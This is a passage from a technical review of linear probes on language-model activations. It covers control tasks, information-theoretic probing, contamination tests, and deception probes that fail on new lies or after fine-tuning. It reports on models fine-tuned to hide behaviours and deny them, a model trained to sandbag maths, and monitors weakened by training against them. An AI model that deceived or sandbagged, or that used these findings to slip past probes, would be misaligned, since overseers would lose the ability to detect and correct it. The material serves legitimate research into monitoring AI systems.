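So selectivity isn't a fixed property of a probe, and it is a poor way to rank probing methods. It still shows how much of a particular score word lookup could explain. The objection doesn't affect the comparison with an untrained network. For the linear probe, the gap between real and random tags grew from 3 points on the untrained GPT-2 to 41 on the trained one. The probe design and the sentences were the same, so the growth must come from how training changed the activations.

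Control tasks are harder to apply to the properties that matter most for safety. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of words, and that how to extend them to whole sentences is less clear. If a researcher gives every message its own random label, nothing in the training messages predicts the label of a new one, so the probe will score at chance on held-out messages however much it can memorise. This test can reveal a mistake in the pipeline, such as test examples leaking into training, but it can't measure the probe's capacity.

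*What are They Thinking?* (2026), which probes language models for concepts, uses two other checks. It replaces the activations with random vectors, which should make accuracy collapse. It also compresses the activations to fewer dimensions, so that the probe has fewer weights, and tests whether accuracy stays high. Both checks help rule out a probe that learned the task by itself, but they don't rule out one that relies on a misleading cue in the text, because such a cue could easily survive compression.

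### Why a powerful enough probe can find almost anything

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued against restricting probes at all. If probing is meant to measure how much information the activation A contains about a label Y, the natural quantity is their mutual information:

I(Y; A) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, and H(Y | A) is the ideal observer's remaining uncertainty, as in Alain and Bengio's argument. A real probe is never better than that observer, so its average cross-entropy on new data is at least H(Y | A). This gives a lower bound:

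I(Y; A) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy of the probe

A more accurate probe gives a tighter bound, so a researcher should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. On this view, there is no difference between the probe having learned the task and the activations containing the information.

They then took the argument a step further. If no two sentences produce the same activations, someone could in principle recover the sentence S from them. It follows that

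I(Y; A) = I(Y; S)

and the activations contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. This doesn't depend on training, so it should hold for random weights too, provided they also keep sentences distinct. A perfect probe would measure something about language and nothing about the network. If a person could tell from a transcript that an assistant is lying, then a powerful enough probe could learn to tell from almost any lossless encoding of that transcript.

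"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" compared activations from BERT, a language model, with a baseline of fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part-of-speech tag was 3.61 bits. The best probe reduced this to 0.23 bits using BERT and 0.39 using fastText, so context accounted for 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it did worse by 4.2%. For grammatical relations between words, BERT did better in every language, but by 12% at most.

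A perfect probe could not produce a negative gain, because BERT's activations also determine the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative gain to fitting imperfect probes on limited data. That explanation weakens the case for ignoring how hard information is to extract, and they also ask future researchers to define ease of extraction properly.

They also object that the ideal solution to a control task is a pure lookup table, so choosing probes for selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. Belinkov reports later work showing that control tasks and comparisons like the one with fastText are almost equivalent in theory and in experiments, so the practical disagreement over baselines is smaller than it seems.

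### Measuring how easily a probe finds a property

A month earlier, Voita and Titov (2020) had proposed a measure of this kind in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Suppose Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0.07 bits when p is 0.95. But Bob doesn't start with a fitted probe, so the total must also include the bits needed for him to get one.

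In their "online" version, Alice sends a small first batch of t₁ labels at the full price of log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of classes. Both fit the same probe to that batch, and Alice uses it to send the next batch more cheaply. They refit on everything sent so far and continue:

codelength = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p(batch i+1 | its activations, probe fitted to batches 1 to i)

An invented example has 1,000 yes-or-no labels in batches of 100, 400 and 500. For an easy property, the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 after training on the first 100 labels. Encoding the labels then takes 100 + 30 + 37 = 167 bits. For a hard property, the probability is still 0.5 after 100 labels and reaches 0.95 only after 500, so encoding takes 100 + 400 + 37 = 537 bits. The final probes are equally good, but the hard property takes more than three times as many bits.

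Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's task, using a probe with two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Codelength, real tags (thousand bits) | Codelength, random tags (thousand bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the fixed word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real ones, as it was for the lookup table in the worked example, but codelength was much shorter for the real tags. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on these vectors ranked the two tasks in the wrong order eight times, and codelength never did. Codelength also varied less with the random seed, whereas the upper layer with the highest accuracy changed from seed to seed.

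ELMo's first layer does better on codelength and its second on selectivity, but the results are compatible. Parts of speech and word identities are both easiest to extract from the first layer, which shortens the codelength but lowers selectivity. A trainer choosing where to place a probe would probably want the short codelength, while someone checking whether a score reflects more than vocabulary would look at selectivity.

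Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy whose upper layers had random weights. When the probe predicted parts of speech from the first layer, its accuracy was similar for the trained and random networks (97.8% versus 95.7%), but the codelength was much shorter for the trained one (192,000 versus 294,000 bits). The method can still rank the networks wrongly. When the task was to tell whether two phrases refer to the same thing, a second version of the code, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave a slightly shorter codelength for the random network at the second layer.

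A short codelength also doesn't show that the probe found the intended property. A probe that only has to detect the word "deceptive" would need very few examples.

### Readable properties that a network doesn't need

Even if a network represents a property, it may not use it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it couldn't help with the task, but probes could still read it from the networks' activations. For one network, probe accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 82.9% when the network was trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing.

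Most of this came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, probe accuracy for the same type of network dropped to 63.1% with past-tense data and 63.8% with ordinary data. A trainer who probed only the finished network might have concluded that the new task had taught it about tense.

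They followed this with a synthetic task that gave them full control. Each example was a pair of strings made of the letters a and b, and the network had to decide whether both began with the same letter. They then inserted the letter c in some strings, always after the first position, and probed for whether a string contained it. They did this in four ways:

- in half of the strings, chosen at random
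- in the first string of a pair whenever it began with a
- in either string whenever it began with a
- in both strings whenever the correct answer was "same"

In the first of the four versions, c is pure noise, and it reveals the whole answer only in the last. The probe detected c well above chance in all four. Networks with smaller activations retained less of c and did the task just as well, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the reason networks retain it. Larger probes didn't consistently find more.

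These were small recurrent networks, and the probes had hidden layers, so the numbers don't apply to linear probes on current models. An untrained network might also preserve traces of c. The general point probably still holds, because training puts little pressure on a network to erase information that doesn't hurt performance.

A monitor only needs the property to be readable from the activations, whether or not the network uses it. Barez and colleagues give the example of linear detectors that identified when a planted backdoor was active, with an AUROC above 0.99. But a trainer who plans to change behaviour by changing a probed direction needs evidence that the behaviour depends on that direction, which requires intervening on the activations.

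### When a probe finds nothing

Early probing papers often took low accuracy to mean that the network didn't represent the property. Barez and colleagues list this inference among the inappropriate uses of probing. A probe gives only a lower bound on the information in an activation, so when accuracy is low, the activation may still contain much more information than the probe found.

A probe can miss a property for many ordinary reasons. The researcher may have picked the wrong layer, as with AlphaZero's threats, or the wrong labels, as with the black and white pieces in Othello. The probe may have had too few examples. The property may also be stored in a nonlinear form, though this is hard to establish. When Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo for which word each word grammatically depends on, their simplest probe scored 89.0% and one with two hidden layers scored 93.9%. The larger probe also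 scored 92.0% on random labels, so the extra 4.9 points could come from information that the simple probe missed or from the larger probe learning the task itself.

A failed probe is more informative if the researcher knows how large a signal it could have detected. One way to find out is to plant a signal of known size in the data and measure how often the method detects it.

### Surface baselines and a current example

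Tests with random labels or an untrained network don't reliably reveal whether a probe is relying on a cue in the text itself. The usual check is to train a classifier that sees only the text, like Reblitz-Richardson's word counter. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) probed for the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts questions by the kind of thinking they demand. Guessing would score 16.7%. A classifier based on word frequencies scored 73%, and one based on general-purpose sentence vectors scored 62%. The probes did better, and the paper concludes that the activations contain more than surface wording. That conclusion is reasonable, but only the margin above 73% supports it, and some other feature of the text could account for part of that margin.

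*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) shows how demanding such a comparison can be when studying benchmark contamination, which occurs when test questions were in a model's training data and its score partly reflects memory. A linear probe has to separate suspect questions from reference questions the model hasn't seen. If memory leaves a trace in the activations, the probe might find it, but it will also use any other difference between the two sets.

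Braun therefore first builds the strongest classifier available using only surface differences. It combines the average of the token vectors before the first layer, short character sequences, simple counts such as length and share of digits, and how predictable the text is to a separate model that can't have memorised it. On WikiMIA, a standard test set for this problem, such a classifier reached an accuracy of about 0.855 without any computation by the model under test. The "seen" texts in WikiMIA are older than the "unseen" ones, so the two can be told apart by topic and style. On passages from the training and validation portions of the Pile, a large text collection, the classifier scored between 0.490 and 0.521, which is chance level.

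This casts doubt on some earlier results. According to Braun, a published activation probe had an AUROC of 0.698 on WikiMIA, but only 0.540 and 0.519 on deliberately contaminated models, where the seen and unseen questions came from the same benchmark.

As further controls, the protocol refits the probe on random labels and on random directions, matches the two sets for length, and splits the reference set at random to confirm that the method finds no difference between the parts. It also uses activations only from the question. With activations from the answer, the probe might detect that the question is easy for the model, which is the effect that contamination is supposed to explain.

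Subtracting the surface classifier's accuracy from the probe's turned out to be an unreliable test for contamination. In simulations with no contamination, a test based on the largest such difference across layers gave a false alarm 3% of the time when the surface classifier had 96 features and 99% of the time when it had 1,200. The probe looked better only because the surface classifier fitted less well with more features and the same number of examples, and its accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570. Anyone who reports that a probe beats a baseline should therefore show that they fitted the baseline equally well.

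Braun instead examines how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer, because an error in the baseline cancels out if it is the same at every layer. To estimate the pattern that surface differences alone produce, the protocol splits the reference questions into two groups that differ on the surface and tests how well a probe can tell them apart. On WikiMIA, accuracy on this placebo varied by up to 29 points between layers and peaked in the middle of the network. A rise in accuracy towards the middle layers therefore doesn't prove that the network has computed the property in question.

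Braun found nothing in any of the four comparisons on the Pile and declined to give a verdict on WikiMIA. The most careful experiment used a model with 1.4 billion weights whose training data included a random half of a benchmark, repeated either 7 or 50 times. Surface differences were almost useless for telling the two halves apart (0.508 to 0.515). One of the four tests looked significant (p = 0.0075), but it was for 7 repetitions, and the tests for 50 repetitions showed smaller effects. The placebo used to correct this result was also an estimate, and it varied more between random splits than the result did. After Braun allowed for this, p rose to 0.0745.

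Braun leaves open whether models have a linear "familiarity" direction. In simulations, the method had an 80% chance of detecting a planted signal worth about one to two points of accuracy. It could have missed a weaker signal, a nonlinear one, or one at a different token position.

### Which controls a claim needs

Belinkov recommends choosing controls according to the question instead of running every control in every study. As general standards, Barez and colleagues recommend using the simplest probe that works, reporting every layer instead of only the best one, and repeating the experiment with different seeds and data splits. Combined with the experiments above, these recommendations suggest the following minimum for each kind of claim.

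| Claim | Controls |
|---|---|
| The property is readable from the activations | Held-out examples, random labels, several seeds and data splits |
| Training made it readable | The same probe on an untrained copy, or on the model before the training in question |
| The probe detects more than wording | The best text-only classifier, fitted as carefully as the probe, and examples matched on surface features |
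| It is easier to read in one layer or model than in another | Codelength, or accuracy with different amounts of probe training data |
| The network doesn't represent it | Other layers, token positions and probe types, and a planted signal of known size |
| The network uses it | An intervention on the activations |

A developer who wants to use a probe to choose data, label answers or supply a reward should first compare it with a text-only classifier. If the classifier performs as well as the probe, the probe may be selecting for wording, and a model can learn new wording without changing its underlying behaviour.

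## Whether a probe still works on new data and on a retrained model

A trainer fits a probe to one dataset and one set of weights. During training, the model starts to write answers that differ from the labelled examples, and every weight update shifts its activations. If either change breaks the probe, the trainer gets wrong labels or rewards without warning, because a probe returns a score for any activation. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model avoids the weight changes, but the probe still has to work on the new answers.

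### Deception probes and new kinds of lie

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) ran an influential test of a deception probe on new data. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt the probe and describe its design in *Did you lie?*. The training examples are shortened facts under honest or deceptive instructions, as in Bajwa and Poesio's dataset. The probe is trained on the last five tokens of each shortened fact at a single layer, and it scores a new answer by averaging over the answer's tokens. In the test scenarios, such as insider trading, the model deceived people without being instructed to, according to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026).

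*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) cites an AUROC of 0.999 on Llama-3.3-70B, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues originally reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the 96% only by copying an apparent mismatch between the original paper and its released code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the harmless answers, although the probe scores each answer by the average over its tokens. With the threshold set on those averages, detection on the role-play test fell to 73.2%, but the AUROC was unaffected.

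Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) covers many more kinds of lie. It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open-weight models, divided into seven datasets, according to *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026). Kretschmar and colleagues tested probes trained on instructed lies, with the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary answers. On most of the datasets, balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate) was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

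Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested whether the activations lacked the information or the probes had learned the wrong direction. They fitted general deception probes for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and compared them with a probe fitted to half of each test dataset and tested on the other half. The table gives AUROC for probes at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. Some probes used activations from the model's answer, and others used the activation after the follow-up question "Was your last response deceptive?"

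| What the model lies about | General probe, on the answer | General probe, after the follow-up | Probe fitted to this dataset, after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, for example whether it is human | 0.84 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Knowing the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

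The activations contained the information in all four cases, but the general probes mostly missed it. Using a different layer wouldn't have fixed this in every case. Moving from one-fifth to two-thirds of the network's depth raised the first general probe's AUROC from 0.76 to 0.84 on lies about the model itself, but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.31 on wrong answers to hazardous questions. The labels for those wrong answers are also doubtful. When Cooney and colleagues used another model to check Llama's part of that dataset, its output contradicted 34% of the labels on supposed lies.

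An AUROC of 0.13 means the probe usually ranks honest answers above lies. Reversing the probe's sign would give 0.87, but a trainer can't know to do that without labelled examples of the new kind of lie. The reversal occurred not only in Mistral but also in Llama-3.3-70B, where the benchmark's own probe scored 0.12 on the same kind of lie.

Nearly all of these lies are denials of knowledge (125 of 139 for Llama), so Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies and 112 honest answers that all consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." At Llama's middle layer, directions built from a model playing deceptive and honest characters separated these lies from the honest answers no better than random directions could. The researchers also built a narrower direction by contrasting questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, each followed by the same denial. It worked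 better, separating lies from honest denials on two of the four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) found a similar gap between how well a probe detects deception on new data and how well a probe could detect it. A deception probe had AUROCs of 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606 on three new datasets, two about insider trading and one about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Probes fitted to those datasets scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, even though they were limited to 100 dimensions of the activation space.

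### Does more varied training data help?

Kumar's experiments on Google's Gemma 3 models suggest that probes can learn the wrong direction when training examples are labelled by the instruction the model received rather than by its answer. On the largest model, a probe fitted to instructed lies scored 1.00 on new lies of that kind, 0.46 on deception in role-play and 0.15 on statements that contradict the model's own beliefs. But in 29 to 41% of the examples labelled as instructed lies, the model had ignored the instruction and answered correctly. The probe's AUROC was 0.998 on those examples and 1.000 on the real lies. It may have detected an intention to deceive, or only the instruction to lie.

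More varied training examples can fix some failures. The largest model's probe fell to chance when the model answered in styles such as a pirate's or Shakespeare's. After Kumar added four styles to the training data, the probe's mean AUROC on four other styles was 0.983.

Training probes on more kinds of deception has had less consistent effects. When Cooney and colleagues used a more varied training set on 31 models, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Fitting a separate probe to each kind of deception isn't reliable either. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the probe built for a given kind was among the three best at detecting it in only 8 of 16 cases.

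The best evidence for using varied training data comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which uses a much larger dataset of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Most are artificial conversations that end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The researchers tested their probes on AI agents that were secretly pursuing a second task. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best language-model monitor that couldn't see the agent's reasoning. Accuracy was still rising when they had used all the training data. Their best probes aren't linear, but on most of the larger models an average of linear probes from several layers came within 0.05 AUROC of them. The exception was Kimi K3, where the linear version scored 0.89 and the best probes scored 0.98.

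### Holding out whole topics

A trainer can check for this kind of failure before using a probe by keeping an entire category out of the probe's training data. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* (2026) did this with a probe for Gemma-3-27B's preferences. The study offered the model pairs of tasks, recorded which one it chose to complete, and used the choices to calculate a preference score for each of 10,000 tasks. A linear probe then predicted the scores from the activation at the end of each task prompt. On new tasks from the same mixture of topics, its predictions correlated with the measured preferences at 0.86.

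Gemma favours maths tasks and avoids harmful requests, so a probe could do well by recognising only the topic. To test this, the study sorted the tasks into 12 topics, fitted the probe on 11 and tested it on the one left out. The correlation fell only to 0.82. With activations from the same model before instruction training, it was 0.63. A baseline given only a general-purpose embedding of each task's text reached 0.35, so the wording explains some of the probe's success on new topics, but far from all of it.

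The probe did worse when the model's preferences changed. The study gave Gemma characters to play and measured its choices again. The correlation was 0.74 for a practical Midwesterner, 0.38 for a villain and −0.16 for a sadist, whose favourite tasks were the harmful requests. Training that changes what a model prefers may resemble a new character more than a new topic, so a good result on held-out topics isn't enough to justify using the probe throughout such training. Training the probe on three characters instead of one, with the number of training tasks fixed at 2,000, raised the average correlation on other characters from 0.49 to 0.67.

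### Very long inputs on Gemini

The hardest change in the data for Google's Gemini probes was prompt length. Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, some of them hidden among whole code repositories. Their harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Training on such prompts worked, but the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory and the cost rose 22-fold, so they looked for a way of pooling tokens that would let a probe learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

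In an invented example, a 100,000-token prompt contains ten harmful tokens in a row that score 8, and the rest score −1. The mean score is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The highest score is 8, so using it instead of the mean would detect the attack. But a longer prompt is also more likely to contain a harmless token that scores 8 by chance, in which case using the highest score would flag a harmless prompt.

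The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected averages over short windows before taking the maximum. For the window of ten tokens that ends at token t, it computes

s(t) = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ, summed over j = t−9, …, t

where vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ its attention weight. The prompt's score is the largest s(t). In the example, with equal weights, the harmful passage still scores 8, while a window with one accidental 8 and nine tokens at −1 scores −0.1.

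| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention pooling | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention pooling, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention pooling in training, highest scores in use | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, then the maximum | 3.0% | 1.2% |

(All but the first of these probes pass the activations through a small neural network before pooling, so they aren't linear.)

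The window probe did almost as well as the one trained on long prompts, but length was only one of the problems. It still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another Gemini model had worked into a story. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable architecture and varied training data. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain. This combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. A trainer who labels data with a probe could likewise use the expensive judge only for uncertain cases.

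### What a change of weights can do

If the old probe still works after a model is retrained, the trainer can keep using it and only needs to check it occasionally. If only a refit probe works, the trainer has to collect activations from the new model and fit again, which normally requires labelled examples throughout training. If neither works, the probe can't guide training, even if it scored well at the start.

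The two-dimensional example from the first section shows how an old probe can fail while the activations still contain the information. The average deceptive activation was (3, 2), the average honest one was (1, 1), and the probe w = (2, 1) scored them 8 and 3. Suppose that fine-tuning rotates every activation by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). The averages move to (−2, 3) and (−1, 1), and the old probe now scores both of them −1. Recomputing the difference of means gives a new probe, w = (−1, 2), which scores them 8 and 3 again.

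### Moving a probe from a base model to a distilled one

Real rotations can be much less harmful. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each base model. One was a chat model from the same developer, and the other was a distilled model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 samples prepared with its reasoning model R1. The safe and unsafe training prompts use the same alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos tested each probe on types of prompt it hadn't seen. The rotation in the table is the change in the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one.

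| Base model | AUROC on base | Rotation, distilled | AUROC change, distilled | Rotation, chat | AUROC change, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

A probe can still separate the classes well after a turn of 30 to 35 degrees, because it measures only the part of the activation that lies along w. If the two classes form equal round clouds and the direction between them turns by an angle θ, the old probe keeps cos θ of the separation. At 30 degrees that is 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.92 only to about 0.89. The probes on the distilled models kept 88 to 98% of the separation, more than the 82 to 86% predicted from the angles, perhaps because some of the rotation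 was in directions that the probe ignores. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", rotated by similar amounts. The angle is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still works, and Tsatsos recommends measuring the probe's accuracy directly.

The AUROC also held up on prompts from OR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse too much, but the thresholds didn't. A threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in the original data caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38 to 68% on the distilled ones. This is tolerable for a trainer who uses a probe only to decide which of two answers scores higher, but one who discards every example above a cutoff has to reset the cutoff for new data and new weights.

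Tsatsos also tested the probes on one model per family trained with reinforcement learning alone. These models had barely changed, so the test could not establish whether probes still work after reinforcement learning. The cosine similarity between their activations and the base model's was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models, and the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002. A longer or more aggressive run might change the activations far more.

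### When the old probe fails but the information survives

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found many more failures. It fitted probes for four properties to two small chat models, at six layers each, and applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 2% of cases after the weights were compressed to lower precision. It fell that much in 43% of cases after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the fixed weights, and in 54% after fine-tuning on top of a compressed model.

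Across all the updates, the probe for private information had such a drop in 57% of cases and the refusal probe in 8%, even though some of the fine-tuning was about refusal. A small drop in AUROC could also come with a larger loss at a strict threshold. For high-stakes requests, the median AUROC fell by 0.014, but the share of these requests that the probe caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by 12 percentage points.

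Duan's probes failed more often than Tsatsos's, even though Duan used LoRA, a lighter intervention than Tsatsos's distillation, so the amount of training can't explain the difference. The choice of layer may matter. Tsatsos picked the best layer for each probe, while Duan's figures include every layer at which the probe had worked reasonably well before the update. Tsatsos also averaged activations over the last eight tokens of the prompt, while Duan used only the last token.

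Refit probes recovered most of what Duan's old probes had lost, so fine-tuning had moved the information without erasing it. In a smaller set of tests, Duan realigned the new activations without labels, and this repaired all 111 probes that needed it. This kind of drift is especially dangerous when the probe is part of the loss. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a frozen probe's score can then fall while the unwanted behaviour continues.

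Leask and Al Moubayed found that, in some cases, simple transformations of the activation space account for part of the poor transfer of probes from base to fine-tuned models. They rewrite a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten of the model's activations, with no loss of accuracy on the task. If fine-tuning rotates the space, the activations for those ten inputs rotate with it, so the same weights give the rotated direction. The rewritten probe is unaffected by any affine transformation, meaning a shift combined with a rotation, stretch or shear. They also found that fine-tuning changes the structure of the space less than other methods suggest.

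Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each input by the angles between its activation and those of several hundred fixed "anchor" examples, then fit a linear probe to the angles. Rotating all the activations together doesn't change these angles. The probes lost less performance than ordinary ones when the model was updated. They also worked when moved between unrelated models, keeping on average at least 85% of their AUROC above chance. Results varied by task. Probes that predicted the correct answer to a question fell from 0.962 to 0.959 on one two-choice test and from 0.891 to 0.725 on another.

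### When a refit probe fails too

Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to hide something, such as a habit of inventing citations, and to deny it when asked. They kept only denials that the model's written reasoning contradicted. The Goldowsky-Dill probe had a median balanced accuracy of only 0.52 on these models, compared with 0.85 on lies told under instruction. Outdated probe weights can't explain this result, because they refitted every detector to each model. The probe's AUROC was 0.75, which suggests that some information remained but that the threshold was badly placed.

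This probe was also close to chance on an ordinary model that was merely instructed to conceal what it knew about the user's gender, so it couldn't detect that kind of lie even without fine-tuning. A second probe, which reads the model's yes-or-no answer to "did you lie in the last message?", had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the instructed model but a median of 0.65 across all the fine-tuned models. That drop is better evidence that the fine-tuning itself made lies harder to detect. A trainer whose refit probe fails can run the same comparison by prompting the original model to behave like the retrained one.

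Hollinsworth and colleagues later got much better results on seven of the same kinds of fine-tuned model and one of their own. They refitted nonlinear probes to each model on their large dataset and reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.997 on five of the eight. The failure of one refitted probe therefore doesn't show that the information is gone. But their probes may have found only what the models' outputs would also reveal. Comparing how likely each model was to admit or deny the lie when asked gave a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probes.

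The worst AUROC, 0.63, was for a model trained to do badly at maths on purpose and deny it. This rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model doing so. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that without the example the model didn't believe it had this hidden goal, in which case its denial wasn't a lie and the probe had nothing to detect.

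## Removing or adding a probed direction, as a test and during fine-tuning

Refitting a probe shows whether a property can still be read from the activations after training, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers edit the activations along the probe's direction while the model runs and check whether its behaviour changes. Developers can make the same edits during fine-tuning to influence what a model learns from its data.

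### The two edits

Ablation removes the part of an activation h that lies along a direction w. When w has length 1, the formula from the first section simplifies to

h − (h·w)w

Steering adds a multiple of the direction instead:

h + αw

A positive α steers towards the property and a negative α steers away from it.

If w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, the activation h = (4, 2) has a score h·w of 4. Ablation subtracts 4w = (2.4, 3.2) and leaves (1.6, −1.2). A second activation, (2, −1), scores 0.4 and becomes (1.76, −1.32). Both now score 0. Steering the original activations with α = −5 instead subtracts (3, 4) from each, giving (1, −2) and (−1, −5), which score −1 and −4.6. Steering therefore lowers both scores by 5 and keeps the difference between them, which ablation erases.

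Ablation tests whether the model needs the information, and steering tests whether pushing activations along the direction is enough to change the behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe another test of sufficiency, activation patching, which copies part of an activation from the model's run on one input into its run on another. The model produces the copied values itself, whereas strong steering can create activations that never occur naturally.

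A score of 0 doesn't guarantee the property is gone. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the average deceptive activation was (3, 2) and the average honest one was (1, 1). Ablating the logistic regression direction, (1, 1), moves these averages to (0.5, −0.5) and (0, 0), so a new probe could still partly separate the classes. Ablating the difference of means, (2, 1), moves both averages to (−0.2, 0.4). When the averages are equal, a new logistic regression can't do better than guessing from the class frequencies.

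### Does the model use what the probe reads?

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues applied ablation to BERT's last layer. They fitted a linear classifier for a grammatical property, projected out its directions, fitted another classifier to what remained, and repeated this until the classifiers did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. In the version shown here, the input included the word to be predicted, so BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94%.

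| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

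The last column comes from a control that removed the same number of random directions. The probes could predict phrase boundaries well (guessing would score 59%), but removing the directions they used did no harm. BERT relied much more on parts of speech. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with the damage from removal, though six is a small sample.

For grammatical relations, however, the method removed 738 of the activations' 768 dimensions, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. As a further control, Elazar and colleagues gave the removed labels back to the model and retrained its final step. Word accuracy recovered to at least 92% for the other five properties but only 74% for grammatical relations, so removing those directions had also destroyed other information.

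Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of these experiments in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. With the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones in two of the three. They then tried mean projection, which removes one difference of means per class, and LEACE, a related method proven to leave no linear information about the property. For the 45 part-of-speech tags, word accuracy fell to 65% with mean projection and 71% with LEACE, but was still 94% after removing the same number of random directions. So BERT does use parts of speech, but removing them lowered accuracy by 23 to 29 percentage points, compared with 82 in the original experiment.

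Early evidence from steering comes from the small network trained on Othello moves described in the first section, in which linear probes can tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) used nonlinear probes to edit the network's activations to match an altered board, and the predicted moves changed accordingly, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) got the same kind of result by editing activations along linear probe directions. This is a strong test because the rules of Othello determine exactly which moves become legal when a piece changes sides. Damaging the network could make its predictions worse, but would be unlikely to make them correct for a different board.

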